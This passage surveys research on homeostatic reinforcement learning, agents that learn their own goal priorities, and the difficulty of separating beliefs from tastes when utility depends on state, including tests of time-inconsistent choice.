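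r = [D(now) − γD(next)] − (1 − γ)D(next)

When the agent adds up its discounted rewards, the bracketed parts cancel from one step to the next and leave only the starting drive D₀, which it can't change. Therefore

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

If γ is less than 1, any plan that maximises the left side of the equation also minimises the total drive on the right, so seeking reward and staying near the set points are the same objective. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point. The equation also holds for a plan with no end, as long as the drive stays bounded.

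An agent at level 60 with γ = 0.9 has two steps to reach 100. If it eats 20 units and then 20 more, its total reward is 1,200 + 0.9 × 400 = 1,560. If it first fasts down to 50 and then eats 50 units, the total is −900 + 0.9 × 2,500 = 1,350. With γ = 1, both plans total 1,600. Without discounting, total reward depends only on the starting and final levels, so the agent would accept near-starvation on the way.

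Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason animals discount the future. The argument is weak because it depends on defining reward as a change in drive. An animal penalised at every moment for its current drive would stay near the set point without discounting.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note a connection with reward shaping, a technique that speeds up learning by adding rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged. The bracketed part of the reward is of this kind, so only the second part, a small penalty for being away from the set point, affects which plan is best. Hull took relief to be the source of reward, but in the rewritten theory the agent maximises stability, and relief mostly helps it learn.

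### Old objections to drive reduction

Keramati and Gutkin address the old objection that rats prefer drinking milk to receiving it straight into the stomach. They argue that animals estimate what food will do for them from its taste and smell, and that this estimate produces the reward. They cite a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths but not one that put it in their stomachs. But how much they took before stopping depended on the total water received by both routes. A simulation of the model reproduces both results.

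This reply weakens the theorem, which now holds only if the estimates are right on average. They can be wrong for saccharin, for example, which tastes nutritious but contains no calories. Very tasty food may also carry a bonus T unrelated to need. In the squared-distance case, adding T to the reward is equivalent to raising the set point by T/2K. If a 10-unit portion carries a bonus of 100, the agent behaves as if its set point were 105 instead of 100, or as if it underestimated its energy level by 5. Choices between portions of one size cannot distinguish a taste for the food from a higher set point, but varying the size could, because the same bonus on a 20-unit portion would shift the apparent set point by only 2.5.

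Hull's theory also had difficulty explaining anticipation, because animals often act before they have any deficit. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, just after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, warming up early is worthwhile because it prevents a larger deviation later. A reflex attached to the cue would produce the same result, so they suggest testing whether animals will learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold.

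The reward formula does not specify how the agent chooses an action. A simple learner stores a value for each action in each state it has experienced. Rats that approached a salt lever when first depleted of sodium would have had no stored values for that state. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version that predicts an action's outcome and calculates its reward from the body's current state. That version could account for the rats' behaviour if its predictions included salt's effect on the sodium deficit.

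### An agent that learns its own priorities

Keramati and Gutkin specify the drive function in advance. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, instead have an agent learn which of its goals should matter most in each situation. They first train a controller that can pursue several goals under any set of weights, and then freeze it. A second network learns a function e that turns the current state s into weights w, which are never negative and add up to 1:

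w = e(s), and the agent takes the action a with the highest w · Q(s, a, w)

Here Q lists how much of each goal's reward the controller predicts after action a, and the dot means multiplying each amount by its weight and adding the results. The second network's only reward is one point for every step the agent survives.

The main test uses a 3 × 3 grid with a fruit tree and a box of one to three batteries. The agent starts with 6 units of energy and uses one per action. A battery refills its energy, while fruit earns achievement points but does not help it survive. The game ends when the agent runs out of energy or asks for help.

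| What controls the agent | Average steps survived | Average fruits collected |
|---|---|---|
| Weights learned from the state | 14.97 | 1.37 |
| Rule: energy only while batteries remain, then achievement only | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| Rule: mostly energy at 3 units or below, otherwise mostly achievement | 11.81 | 1.47 |
| Best fixed weights (half and half) | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| No weights, trained directly on survival | 16.00 | 0.09 |

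The learned weights beat every fixed setting and both hand-written rules, though the better rule came close. In a typical episode the agent prioritised energy until it had collected a battery, switched to fruit, and returned to energy as its supply ran low. When it put nearly all the weight on achievement, no battery was left in 93% of cases.

Fruit probably matters at that point because it keeps the agent playing. With the weight on energy and no batteries left, the frozen controller tends to ask for help, which ends the game. Someone who inferred the agent's tastes from its weights would conclude that it values fruit more when the batteries run out, but the survival objective gives fruit no value. Moment by moment, the controller pursues batteries or fruit without taking survival into account, much as a drive would, but training set the weights to serve a single goal.

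The agent that acted through weights survived about one step less than the version trained directly on survival. Liu and colleagues prove that this loss can be zero if the controller's repertoire includes the best action for every state. Otherwise, the possible loss depends on how far the repertoire falls short, and grows the further ahead the agent looks. They attribute the missing step to a limited repertoire, but leave varying the repertoire and measuring the loss to future work. Imperfect training of the weights could also explain some of the loss. A harder version with a third goal, safety, produced a similar gap (14.81 steps against 16.26).

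Liu and colleagues use "emotional preference" only for this shifting of priorities and do not claim that the agent feels anything. They tested it only in small artificial worlds, with survival as the sole overall goal. The agent's energy level carries over from step to step, but nothing like a mood does, so the same situation always produces the same weights whatever happened before. For example, the agent could not stay frightened after a danger had passed. The weights often stay constant for several steps, but perhaps only because the situation has not changed much. Liu and colleagues suggest setting the weights from a memory that each new situation updates.

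### When the translation works

For a drive to work as a reward, the agent's internal variables must be part of the state from which it learns, as Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) note in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*. Suppose an agent in the squared-distance example finds food equally often at level 60 and at level 90 but cannot detect its own level. It learns that food is worth 400 on average, and will accept a penalty of 300 to get it every time. An agent that knew its level would accept the penalty at 60, where the food is worth 700, and refuse it at 90, where the food is worth 100. The agent also has to predict its future levels, or it will not prepare for them.

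Even when an agent can observe its needs, it may fail to learn the behaviour that maximises its reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, with extra reward for relieving three artificial needs. The total drive started at 0.75, so relief could never earn more than 0.75 in an episode. Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero. The best plan was to use it once or twice and still reach the goal, for a total of at least 1.46. But only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The failed agents kept their needs low, acted almost at random and earned about 0.7. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, all 20 runs learned the task. Metoyer suggests that near-random behaviour already earned most of the available relief, which made the rare reward for reaching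 the goal hard to learn from, but did not test this. The theorem describes the best possible behaviour, so an agent that satisfies its needs and neglects its task may still have an ordinary reward function.

A single agent may also be the wrong design for handling several needs. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023) found that a collection of subagents, each responsible for one need, kept a simulated body in balance better than a single agent did. Competing drives can therefore serve an overall goal well, even though no subagent pursues it.

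### When the translation fails

Drive theory cannot be rewritten as reward maximisation when an internal state changes behaviour without affecting how the agent evaluates outcomes. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), a proposal for giving AI systems something like bodily needs, has internal variables affect behaviour in two ways. Deviations from the preferred range reduce the reward, and the variables also directly alter the agent's choice of action. The first effect fits Keramati and Gutkin's theory, but the second could be a drive in the strict sense. A reward function also does not explain drug use in a hot mode, where a cue triggers use whatever the consequences, though it can describe the harm.

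Moving set points cause a different problem. Keramati and Gutkin assume that set points are fixed, and behaviour that seems to show a moving one may come from planning around a fixed one, as when the rats warmed up before their alcohol. But some set points may really move. *Cocaine Addiction as a Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning Disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) models cocaine as quickly correcting a deviation from the set point, while long-term use slowly shifts the set point itself. Its simulations reproduce escalating use and relapse.

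Suppose a user's level is 100 and the set point drifts from 100 to 120. The drive rises from 0 to 400 although the level has not changed, and a dose that adds 20 units now gives a reward of 400 instead of −400. If the rise in drive does not count as negative reward, the agent can gain reward by raising its set point and then raising its level to match. Counting the rise restores the theorem, but only for the gap between the level and the set point, which the agent can also close by moving the set point. An agent with an energy level of 60 can remove its drive completely by lowering its set point to 60, but it is just as short of food as before.

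## Telling beliefs from tastes when utility depends on the state

A modeller who writes down a drive function knows what the agent values, but an observer who sees only the agent's choices must infer both what it values and what it expects. When value depends on the state, the same choices fit many combinations of the two. In the earlier meal example, a person who will order an evening meal at any price below 8 may have the tripled hungry line and put the chance of hunger at 0.5, or have the original hungry line and put the chance at 0.75. Both combinations lead to the same morning orders, so an observer can't tell from those orders which one is correct.

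### Probability times value

Savage's theory promises to recover a person's beliefs from their bets. Suppose that either A or B will happen, and that a person is indifferent between a bet that pays 100 dollars in A and a bet that pays 100 dollars in B. It seems to follow that they think A and B equally likely. But if receiving nothing counts as zero in both states, the expected utilities of the two bets are

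p(A) × u(100, A) and p(B) × u(100, B)

and indifference shows only that these products are equal. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 fit, with the money worth 1 in each state. So do probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, with the money worth four times as much in A, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

The same trick works for any number of states and outcomes. Take any other probabilities q(s), none of them zero, and define a new utility function

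w(x, s) = p(s)u(x, s) / q(s)

Then q(s)w(x, s) equals p(s)u(x, s) everywhere, so no choice changes.

Savage gets a unique probability for A, 0.5, by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state. His axioms do not justify this assumption. State neutrality, for example, requires only that the ranking of outcomes stays the same across states. The person meets this requirement by preferring more money to less in both A and B, however much more the money is worth in A.

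It may not be clear which outcomes have a constant value. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated this in 1990 with two currencies. Suppose a pound costs 1 dollar in A and 4 dollars in B, and utility rises in proportion to money. If dollars keep their value across states, the person above gives A a probability of 0.5. If pounds keep their value instead, 100 dollars is worth 100 pounds in A and only 25 in B, so the probability of A is 0.2. Both descriptions satisfy Savage's axioms.

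When the economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter, Savage agreed that it was serious but replied, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas 2023, *Belief identification by proxy*).

This problem doesn't matter when the aim is to predict more bets on the same events, which requires only the products of probability and utility. It does matter to someone planning to change what people believe. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, gives the example of people who don't wear seat belts. If they find the belts uncomfortable, the government should redesign them, but if they think only reckless drivers crash, it should publish the accident figures. In the betting example, suppose somebody convinces the person that A and B are equally likely. If they already thought so, they stay indifferent between the bets. If they had given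 A a probability of 0.2, the bet on A is now worth four times as much to them as the bet on B.

### A husband's bets

Aumann's letter describes a man whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), the man, Mr Smith, is a surgeon, and his wife asks a decision theorist to find out from his bets what he really thinks of her chances. He in fact thinks they are even. An amount of money x is worth x to him if she lives, and Baccelli considers four ways he might value it if she dies.

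He might become more cautious, so that x is worth only √x. Suppose he can bet on her death or on a narrower event, such as her recovering within a week, which he gives a probability of 0.1. With a prize of 100 dollars, the bet on quick recovery is worth 10 to him and the bet on death 5. With a prize of 9 dollars, they are worth 0.9 and 1.5. The event he seems to think more likely depends on the size of the prize, which breaks another of Savage's axioms. Or he might renounce worldly goods, so that x is worth −x. He would then rather bet on something impossible than on her death, which breaks state neutrality.

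In both these cases, an observer can at least see from the broken axiom that something is wrong. But if the man would merely enjoy everything half as much after his wife's death, so that x is worth x/2, his bets satisfy every axiom and match those of a man who thinks she has a two-in-three chance of living. If he would be so devastated that money meant nothing to him, he bets like a man who is certain she will live. Baccelli concludes that an observer can safely infer only that a person who cares what they receive in some event thinks the event has at least some chance of happening.

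### Hypothetical choices

One remedy is to ask people to suppose that the probabilities are known. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) describes a football fan deciding whether to go to the stadium or watch on television. Before hearing the forecast, the fan can say which they would prefer if the chance of rain were 15%. The method requires people to rank all such lotteries, with stated probabilities for both the prize and the state.

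These rankings reveal u(x, s), because the fan's own beliefs about the weather do not affect them. Real choices reveal the products p(s)u(x, s), and dividing these by u(x, s) gives the probabilities. If hypothetical rankings show that 100 dollars is worth four times as much in A as in B, and the person is indifferent between real bets that pay 100 dollars in A or in B, they must give A a probability of 0.2. The method requires the hypothetical and real rankings to agree within each state. It can also distinguish the devastated husband from the confident one, since only the confident one would care about money if, hypothetically, his wife died.

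The later theory in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) relies on preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. Baccelli points out that rankings under a single distribution are not enough. The observer cannot tell whether the person has adopted the stated probabilities, and if not, the same rescaling applies again. The person also has to compare lotteries with conflicting probabilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed a similar method, in which an auxiliary experiment such as a spin of a wheel determines both the prize and the state.

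Some of the comparisons are strange. The fan has to rank getting wet in the stadium against watching at home while the sun shines, and Mr Smith has to rank "100 dollars and she lives" against "nothing and she dies", a choice nobody can offer him. Karni and Schmeidler admit that such situations are hard to imagine, but reply that people do choose between different probabilities. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land has changed their chances of survival.

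### Influence, information and proxies

That traveller's choice suggests a second remedy, which the economist Drèze has developed since the 1950s. If an agent can influence the state, its actions change the probabilities while leaving the values alone. Suppose that the person who is indifferent between the bets on A and B can take an action that doubles the worth of a bet on A and cuts the worth of a bet on B by a quarter. If p was the probability of A beforehand, it is now 2p, and the probability of B is 0.75(1 − p). These must add up to 1:

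2p + 0.75(1 − p) = 1

so p = 0.2. Had the person thought A and B equally likely, the new probabilities would have added up to 1.375.

New information can also separate beliefs from tastes if its own probability is known. Drèze's example is a sailor crossing from Bermuda to the Azores with a storm building. Taking on a crew makes a storm less likely to dismast the boat but does not affect the storm, while tomorrow's forecast changes the probability of meeting the storm at all. Together, the crew and the forecast are enough to separate the sailor's beliefs about the three outcomes (no storm, minor damage and dismasting) from how much money is worth in each, but neither is enough alone. In general, the method needs at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. Drèze concedes that this condition will fail in many, and probably most, situations.

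The condition is also stronger than it may look. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019), an agent can change the probability of each of three states, but the first and third stay equally likely, so the probabilities are p, 1 − 2p and p. Probabilities of p/2, 1 − 2p and 3p/2 would lead to exactly the same choices if the values in the three states were multiplied by 2, 1 and 2/3. Mononen describes another failure, when the observer sees only the bets. If one state is better than the other whatever the bets pay, the agent always does its utmost to bring that state about, so the observer cannot detect the agent's influence. Mr Smith would be an example if he were operating on his wife himself.

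Baccelli objects that even when the method works, it recovers what agents expect to happen given their own actions. Someone who wants an expert's opinion to guide their own decision usually wants a belief that does not depend on the expert's actions.

Tsakas avoids the need for influence by adding a second event, the proxy. A woman's husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he stays paralysed. Her indifference implies that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery if money is worth the same to her either way, but 75% if it is worth three times as much when he is well and they can enjoy it together.

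Now suppose she knows he is in a drug trial with a 50% chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo. Once his health is settled, she has no reason to care which he received, so her bets on which it was reveal her beliefs. Say she thinks there is a 60% chance he received the drug if he recovers and a 20% chance if he does not. If r is her probability of recovery, then 0.6r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.5, so r is 75%, and money must be worth three times as much to her when he is well.

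The calculation assumes that she believes the 50% figure and that money is worth the same to her whether he recovered with or without the drug. Tsakas presents this as replacing an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. That seems fair here, but every new case needs its own proxy.

### Whether a solution must go beyond choices

Baccelli argues in the 2015 paper that for agents who cannot influence the events, any complete solution needs preferences that no choice could reveal. The argument is strongest for the husband who would enjoy everything half as much, because rival descriptions of him imply the same choices, so choice data cannot favour one over another. Savage's own solution needs such preferences too. If 100 dollars is worth the same to Mr Smith whether or not his wife lives, then he is indifferent between two situations he could never choose between.

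When the ranking of outcomes itself changes with the state, the argument is less conclusive. Baccelli imagines an agent for whom money x is worth x, −x, √x and −√x in four different states, and knows of no method that could recover the agent's beliefs from choices alone. This example is a good challenge to existing methods, but it does not prove that no such method is possible. Tsakas's method uses only bets, but they cannot establish that the wife has no stake in the proxy. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) similarly finds that comparisons within a state leave both probability and utility undetermined.

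Baccelli also held that the problem affects agents who do not maximise expected utility, but Mononen shows that many of them escape it. Someone buying health insurance, for example, might have no idea how likely an injury is and judge each policy by its worst case. They would buy cover until they were equally well off injured or healthy. If they end up with 130 when injured and 90 when healthy, those two outcomes must be worth the same to them, so an ordinary purchase has revealed how they compare outcomes across states. An expected-utility maximiser might buy the same policy, but only the worst-case buyer would make the two outcomes equally valuable at every price.

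Mononen proves that this works for a wide class of models if the agent is uncertain enough about the probabilities that no trade-off between states has a fixed expected value. The three-state example doesn't meet this condition because two of the states are always equally likely. Neither does expected utility, which Mononen calls a "knife-edge case", because it allows only one probability for each state. But the method recovers a range of probabilities, which for the insurance buyer runs from 0 to 1, so it identifies the buyer's tastes much more precisely than their expectations.

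### Fear

Fear is an internal state, not an event that people bet on, and an observer can watch the same person choose when calm and when afraid. But fear may change both what a person expects and what they value, and their choices still reveal only the product of probability and utility. Suppose someone would pay 10 when calm, and 40 when afraid, to avoid a path with a loose dog on it. When calm, they put the chance of a bite at 1% and consider a bite as bad as losing 1,000. Fear may have raised their estimate of the chance to 4%, made a bite as bad to them as losing 4,000, or doubled both. Fitting a state-dependent utility function to these choices with the probability held at 1% would treat any exaggerated expectation as a change in taste.

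A money bet could help to separate beliefs from tastes. A calm person who thinks the dog has a 1% chance of biting them should pay 1 for a ticket that pays 100 if it does. If fear only raises that probability to 4%, they will pay 4 when afraid, and if it changes only how bad a bite is, they will still pay 1. This assumes that money is worth as much to them after a bite as without one, and that fear does not change this. The assumption is more plausible if the bet is on whether the dog will bite a stranger, though frightened people may exaggerate the danger to themselves more than the danger to others.

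The observer could ask people how likely a bite is, but they may not act on the number they give. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) examines whether language models act on the probabilities they state. If a model does, other features of the context should not help predict its action once that probability is known. The paper proves that this holds even for agents that weigh losses more heavily than gains, provided the context affects their evaluation only through their beliefs. A context that, like fear, also changed what the model valued could make it fail this test even if it acted on the probability it stated.

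## Which changes of choice a state-dependent utility can explain

If an observer can invent a new internal state for every choice, some function u(x, s) will fit any behaviour, including any behaviour a drive could produce. State-dependent utility therefore rules out more behaviour when the observer has less freedom to invent states.

### Counting the rankings

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider a person who picks one option from every possible menu. If the person always uses the same ranking, removing an option they did not pick never changes their choice. A diner breaks this rule by ordering chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two rankings can explain the diner's choices, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Preferring steak when the menu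 includes frog's legs makes sense if they are a sign of a good kitchen.

A set of rankings can explain any pattern of choices, since each menu could have its own ranking. Kalai and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by how few rankings it needs. Three dishes allow 24 patterns, because each of the three two-dish menus has 2 possible choices and the full menu has 3. Only 6 of these patterns can be explained with one ranking, and the rest need two. Four dishes allow 20,736 patterns, of which 24 can be explained with one ranking and none needs more than three.

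N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain choices among N options. Let b be the person's choice from the full menu, and give every other option a its own ranking, with a first and b second. If the person picks a from some menu, a's ranking explains it. If they pick b from a smaller menu, the ranking of any option missing from that menu explains it, because b comes next. Kalai and colleagues also prove that nearly all patterns of choice need this many rankings when N is large. An account of choices among twenty options therefore excludes a great many patterns if it uses two rankings, but none if it uses nineteen.

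A single ranking can explain some behaviour that looks like a switch between two modes. Kalai and colleagues give a pair of examples about morality and self-interest that carry over to food. Suppose someone eats the healthiest dish on offer if it is healthy enough, and otherwise eats the tastiest. A single ranking covers this, with the healthy-enough dishes first, in order of health, and the rest after them in order of taste. But suppose the person eats the healthiest dish unless it tastes too unpleasant, and then eats the tastiest. Offered soup and cake, they take the soup. Offered soup, cake and raw cabbage, they find the cabbage, the healthiest of the three, too unpleasant and take the cake. No single ranking allows both choices, because the first puts soup above cake and the second puts cake above soup.

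The number of rankings is a crude measure, as Kalai and colleagues admit. If the observer records only size, explaining the choices of someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake requires three rankings for eight slices and ten for a thousand. One ranking is enough once the observer knows that the person dislikes looking greedy. The explanation of the diner's choices is also appealing partly because a simple rule determines which ranking applies. An explanation based on hunger needs such a rule too, but the rule can't come from the menu, because a hungry person and a sated one may choose differently from the same menu.

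### A changing taste for one good

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) prove in *Prices versus Preferences* that changes in the taste for just one good can explain any finite record of prices and purchases, provided the person never buys the same amount of that good twice.

For example, suppose someone buys 1 packet of tobacco and 2 meals when a packet costs 1 and a meal costs 2. Later, a packet costs 2 and a meal costs 1, and they buy 2 packets and 1 meal. Each time they spend 5, although the other combination would have cost 4. Nobody with fixed tastes who prefers more to less would do this. The purchases make sense if the money value they place on a packet is more than 1 higher on the second occasion. In that case, their second purchase is what someone with unchanged tastes might choose if a packet cost less than 1.

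Since some change of taste will always fit, Adams and colleagues calculate the smallest one that does, which in this example is just over 1 per packet. They applied the method to British household spending since 1980 and found that tastes had moved away from tobacco more among highly educated people. The real change may have been larger than the minimum, but the minimum is still informative because an explanation becomes less believable as the change of taste it requires grows.

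### Plans and revisions

In many experiments on self-control, people choose in advance and later get a chance to choose again. In one such experiment, in Amsterdam, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about a fifth did so on the day. Economists often cite this as a classic case of time inconsistency. In *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (working paper 2021, final version 2026), Strack and Taubinsky ask whether time-consistent people could have produced the same results.

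The time-consistent agent has a state-dependent utility function u(x, s). It learns its state s after choosing in advance but before revising. In each state, its revised ranking must follow u(x, s). Its advance ranking must follow the average of u(x, s) across the states, weighted by their true probabilities. The observer sees the advance ranking and how often each later ranking occurs, but not the states. This setup assumes more data than any real experiment provides, since experimenters usually see each person revise only once or twice.

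In Strack and Taubinsky's snack example, people feel gorged on the day with probability 0.2, and the unhealthy snack is then worse than the healthy one by 5. With probability 0.8 they feel normal, and the unhealthy snack is better by 1. Its expected advantage is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2

so a person who doesn't yet know their state plans to have the healthy snack, and on four days out of five switches to the unhealthy one. They have no problem with self-control. The plan insures them against being stuck with a chocolate bar when they are already too full, and they drop it when the insurance turns out to be unnecessary.

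To match the experiment, suppose that 38% of people do not know their state in advance and 62% do. All of the first group plan the healthy snack, as do the fifth of the second group who know they will be gorged, for a total of about 50%. On the day, only the 20% who feel gorged choose it. About 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way. (The working paper puts the switchers at 38%, but that is everyone who didn't know their state, including the fifth of them who keep to the plan.)

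The main theorem concerns single-peaked preferences. The options lie along a line, such as the share of a job to do today. In every state, the person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Preferences between only two options are always single-peaked. If the observer knows the complete advance ranking, time-consistent expected utility cannot explain the person's choices only if the person preferred one option to another in advance but prefers the other in every later state. The appendix to the published version calls this a sure direct preference reversal (Strack and Taubinsky earlier called it a simple dominance violation).

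This test is very hard to fail. To fail it, someone who plans to do half of a job today would have to revise the plan in the same direction every time. If they do less than planned on 99 days and more on the hundredth, a time-consistent utility function can still fit their choices. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment on revised choices whose data fail the test.

### Why the theorem holds

With two options, a state-dependent utility can explain an advance plan to eat the healthy snack as long as that snack is chosen on some days. Choices in a given state show which option is better but not by how much. If the healthy snack is better on a fraction f of days, the observer can set its disadvantage on the other days to 1 and make its advantage on the better days as large as necessary. The plan makes sense if that advantage is greater than (1 − f)/f. In the snack example f is 0.2, so any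 advantage above 4, such as 5, is enough. If the healthy snack were better on only one day in a hundred, the advantage would have to exceed 99.

With more options, the numbers have to satisfy many comparisons at once. Strack and Taubinsky's proof removes options one at a time, starting with the one that ranks last in advance. If this option beats some other option in every later state, that pair is already a sure reversal. If it does not, one can choose utilities that push its average value down as far as necessary and leave the average of every other option alone. It can then never cause a contradiction, so the proof sets it aside and moves on to the next. (This sketch leaves out ties and comparisons that the observer has not seen.)

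The second step relies on single-peaked preferences, and the result fails without them. Number six options from 1 to 6 in ascending order of the advance ranking. Suppose that there are two later states, with these rankings from worst to best:

first state: 2, 3, 6, 1, 4, 5

second state: 4, 1, 2, 5, 6, 3

No pair reverses in both states, but no time-consistent utility function can produce these rankings. Compare a lottery with equal chances of options 1, 3 and 5 to one with equal chances of options 2, 4 and 6. In both later states, the first lottery's best, middle and worst options are each better than the second's, yet the second lottery is better in the advance ranking. Choices among several unrelated foods can therefore fail a test that choices along a line would pass. Strack and Taubinsky show that choices cannot fail this test if every option is the favourite in some state, as many standard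 statistical models of choice assume.

The theorem depends on the observer's freedom to scale each state's utilities, as in the earlier meal example, where the hungry line was tripled. Scaling changes no choice within a state, so the observer can adjust the scales until the utilities match the advance choice.

This also limits what a good fit can show about drives. Suppose that on four days out of five the sight of chocolate makes someone grab it, whatever they prefer, and that on the fifth day they eat the fruit they planned. Their record is the same as in the snack example, so a state-dependent utility function fits it perfectly, but the fit is no evidence that preferences produced the behaviour. Mistaken forecasts, including projection bias, can also go undetected, because records of plans and revisions alone aren't enough to distinguish them from new information.

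### One set of effort data, many estimates

Economists often use revised plans to estimate how strong present bias is, as well as to show that it exists. Suppose a person divides a job between two days, with difficulties θ₁ and θ₂, and that the cost of effort rises with its square. On the first day, they choose the share x to do immediately that minimises

θ₁x² + βθ₂(1 − x)²

Here β is the present-bias factor, which the quasi-hyperbolic formula given earlier calls γ. The best share is βθ₂ / (θ₁ + βθ₂).

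Someone with β = 1 has no present bias. If both days have an expected difficulty of 1, they plan in advance to split the work evenly. If they then learn whether the second day will be easy (0.4) or hard (1.6), with equal chances of each, they do 29% or 62% of the job on the first day. The average is 45%, which looks like procrastination. If they instead learn whether the first day is easy or hard, they do 71% or 38% that day, for an average of 55%, and seem unusually keen to get the work done. A time-consistent person can therefore appear biased in either direction, depending on what they learn between planning and working.

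Strack and Taubinsky apply this point to made-up data that roughly match a 2015 experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger. The person plans to split the work evenly, then does an average of 45% of it on the first day, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The table gives the β that an observer would infer under each of seven assumptions about information, all of which fit these data exactly.

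| What the person learns, and when | β if cost rises with the square of effort | β if cost rises with the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Both difficulties on the first day; independent and equally uncertain | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| First day's difficulty in advance, second day's on the first day | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Second day's difficulty in advance, first day's on the first day | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| First day's difficulty on the first day, second day's only later; independent | 0.72 | 0.41 |
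| Both on the first day; the second equals the first times a random factor | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| First on the first day; the second tends to be further from normal | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| First on the first day; the second tends to be closer to normal | 0.56 | 0.15 |

A β of 0.15 means the person almost ignores tomorrow's effort when deciding today, and a β of 8.17 means tomorrow's effort weighs about eight times as much as today's. The usual statistical method corresponds to the first row, and its estimate is neither an upper nor a lower limit, because other rows lie on both sides of it. For the actual 2015 data, Strack and Taubinsky calculate that if difficulty can vary in this way, β could be anywhere from 0.66 to 1.12, even after they exclude the most extreme 20% of the individual estimates.

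Something that varies from one occasion to the next accounts for most of the revisions people make to their plans. An economist could argue that people in a short experiment learn very little between planning and working, so the unobserved changes must be small, but then the same people should revise their plans in much the same way each time. Strack and Taubinsky cite a food experiment by Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger that put people through the procedure twice. The correlation between a person's two tendencies to switch to less healthy food was between 0.2 and 0.33, so stable differences between people explain only 4% to 11% of the variation. In the 2015 effort data, they explain at most 2%. The rest could come from changes of taste, new information, carelessness, or an impulse that strikes only on some days.

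### What restores content

An independent measure of the state helps most. Suppose an experimenter can measure hunger and asks people in advance what they want if they are hungry and what they want if they aren't. A time-consistent person has to follow whichever plan applies, so a single departure is evidence against time consistency unless something else relevant has changed. Strack and Taubinsky note in the appendix to the final version of their paper that tests using observed states, such as hunger, the last meal or the weather, are much more restrictive than tests based on revisions alone.

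The Amsterdam snack experiment partly accounted for people's states by using time of day as a proxy for hunger. Hunger can't explain why people who were sated on both occasions switched to unhealthy snacks, but an unmeasured passing craving could. The experiment's evidence of projection bias is less vulnerable to this kind of explanation, because it comes from comparing two sets of plans, and the theorem covers only comparisons between plans and revisions. Today's hunger predicts almost nothing about next week's, so time-consistent people should have made the same plans whether they were hungry or sated when planning, however much their tastes varied later.

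Limits on the number of states, or on how much their importance can differ, also make a state-dependent explanation easier to test. If there is only one possible later state, any reversal is a sure reversal. With several states, an observer might assume that the choice never matters more than three times as much in one state as in another. This would rule out the state-dependent explanation of the snack example, which requires a ratio above 4. The choice of limit is a matter of judgement, but setting one makes it possible for observed choices to contradict the explanation.

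We may also know in which direction a state changes choices. In the formula that Adams and colleagues use, a stronger taste for tobacco never leads someone to buy less of it at the same prices and budget. If health warnings can only have weakened the taste, a rise in purchases with prices and budgets unchanged would contradict the account. Similarly, the time-consistent explanation of the snack choices assumes that people keep to the healthy snack because they are full. It would count against this explanation if people who had just eaten a large lunch switched to chocolate as often as everyone else.

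Finally, the observer can measure value in something whose own value stays the same. Strack and Taubinsky imagine asking people, both in advance and on the day, how much money they would give up for the snack they prefer, with payment well in the future. Suppose that in advance someone would pay 1 dollar to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, they would pay 1 dollar for the unhealthy snack with probability 0.8 and 5 dollars for the healthy one with probability 0.2. The average value of having the healthy snack is then

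0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.20 dollars

A time-consistent person would have offered 20 cents in advance, so this person is not time-consistent. The choices are the same as in the original example, but the observer can now measure the sizes of the advantages in money instead of assuming them freely.

The method works only if hunger does not affect the value of distant money. This is plausible for small sums, but in the fasting experiment described earlier, hungry people also became less patient about money, which would make them more willing to give up distant dollars for a snack today. Augenblick and Rabin's transcription experiment is more likely to meet the equivalent condition for tiredness, because it paid participants later for unpleasant work, and tiredness has no obvious effect on the value of next month's wages. Strack and Taubinsky regard its estimate of present bias as plausibly identified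 for this reason. The method could also use effort a year away instead of money, since people are unlikely to learn anything this week about how hard that effort will be.

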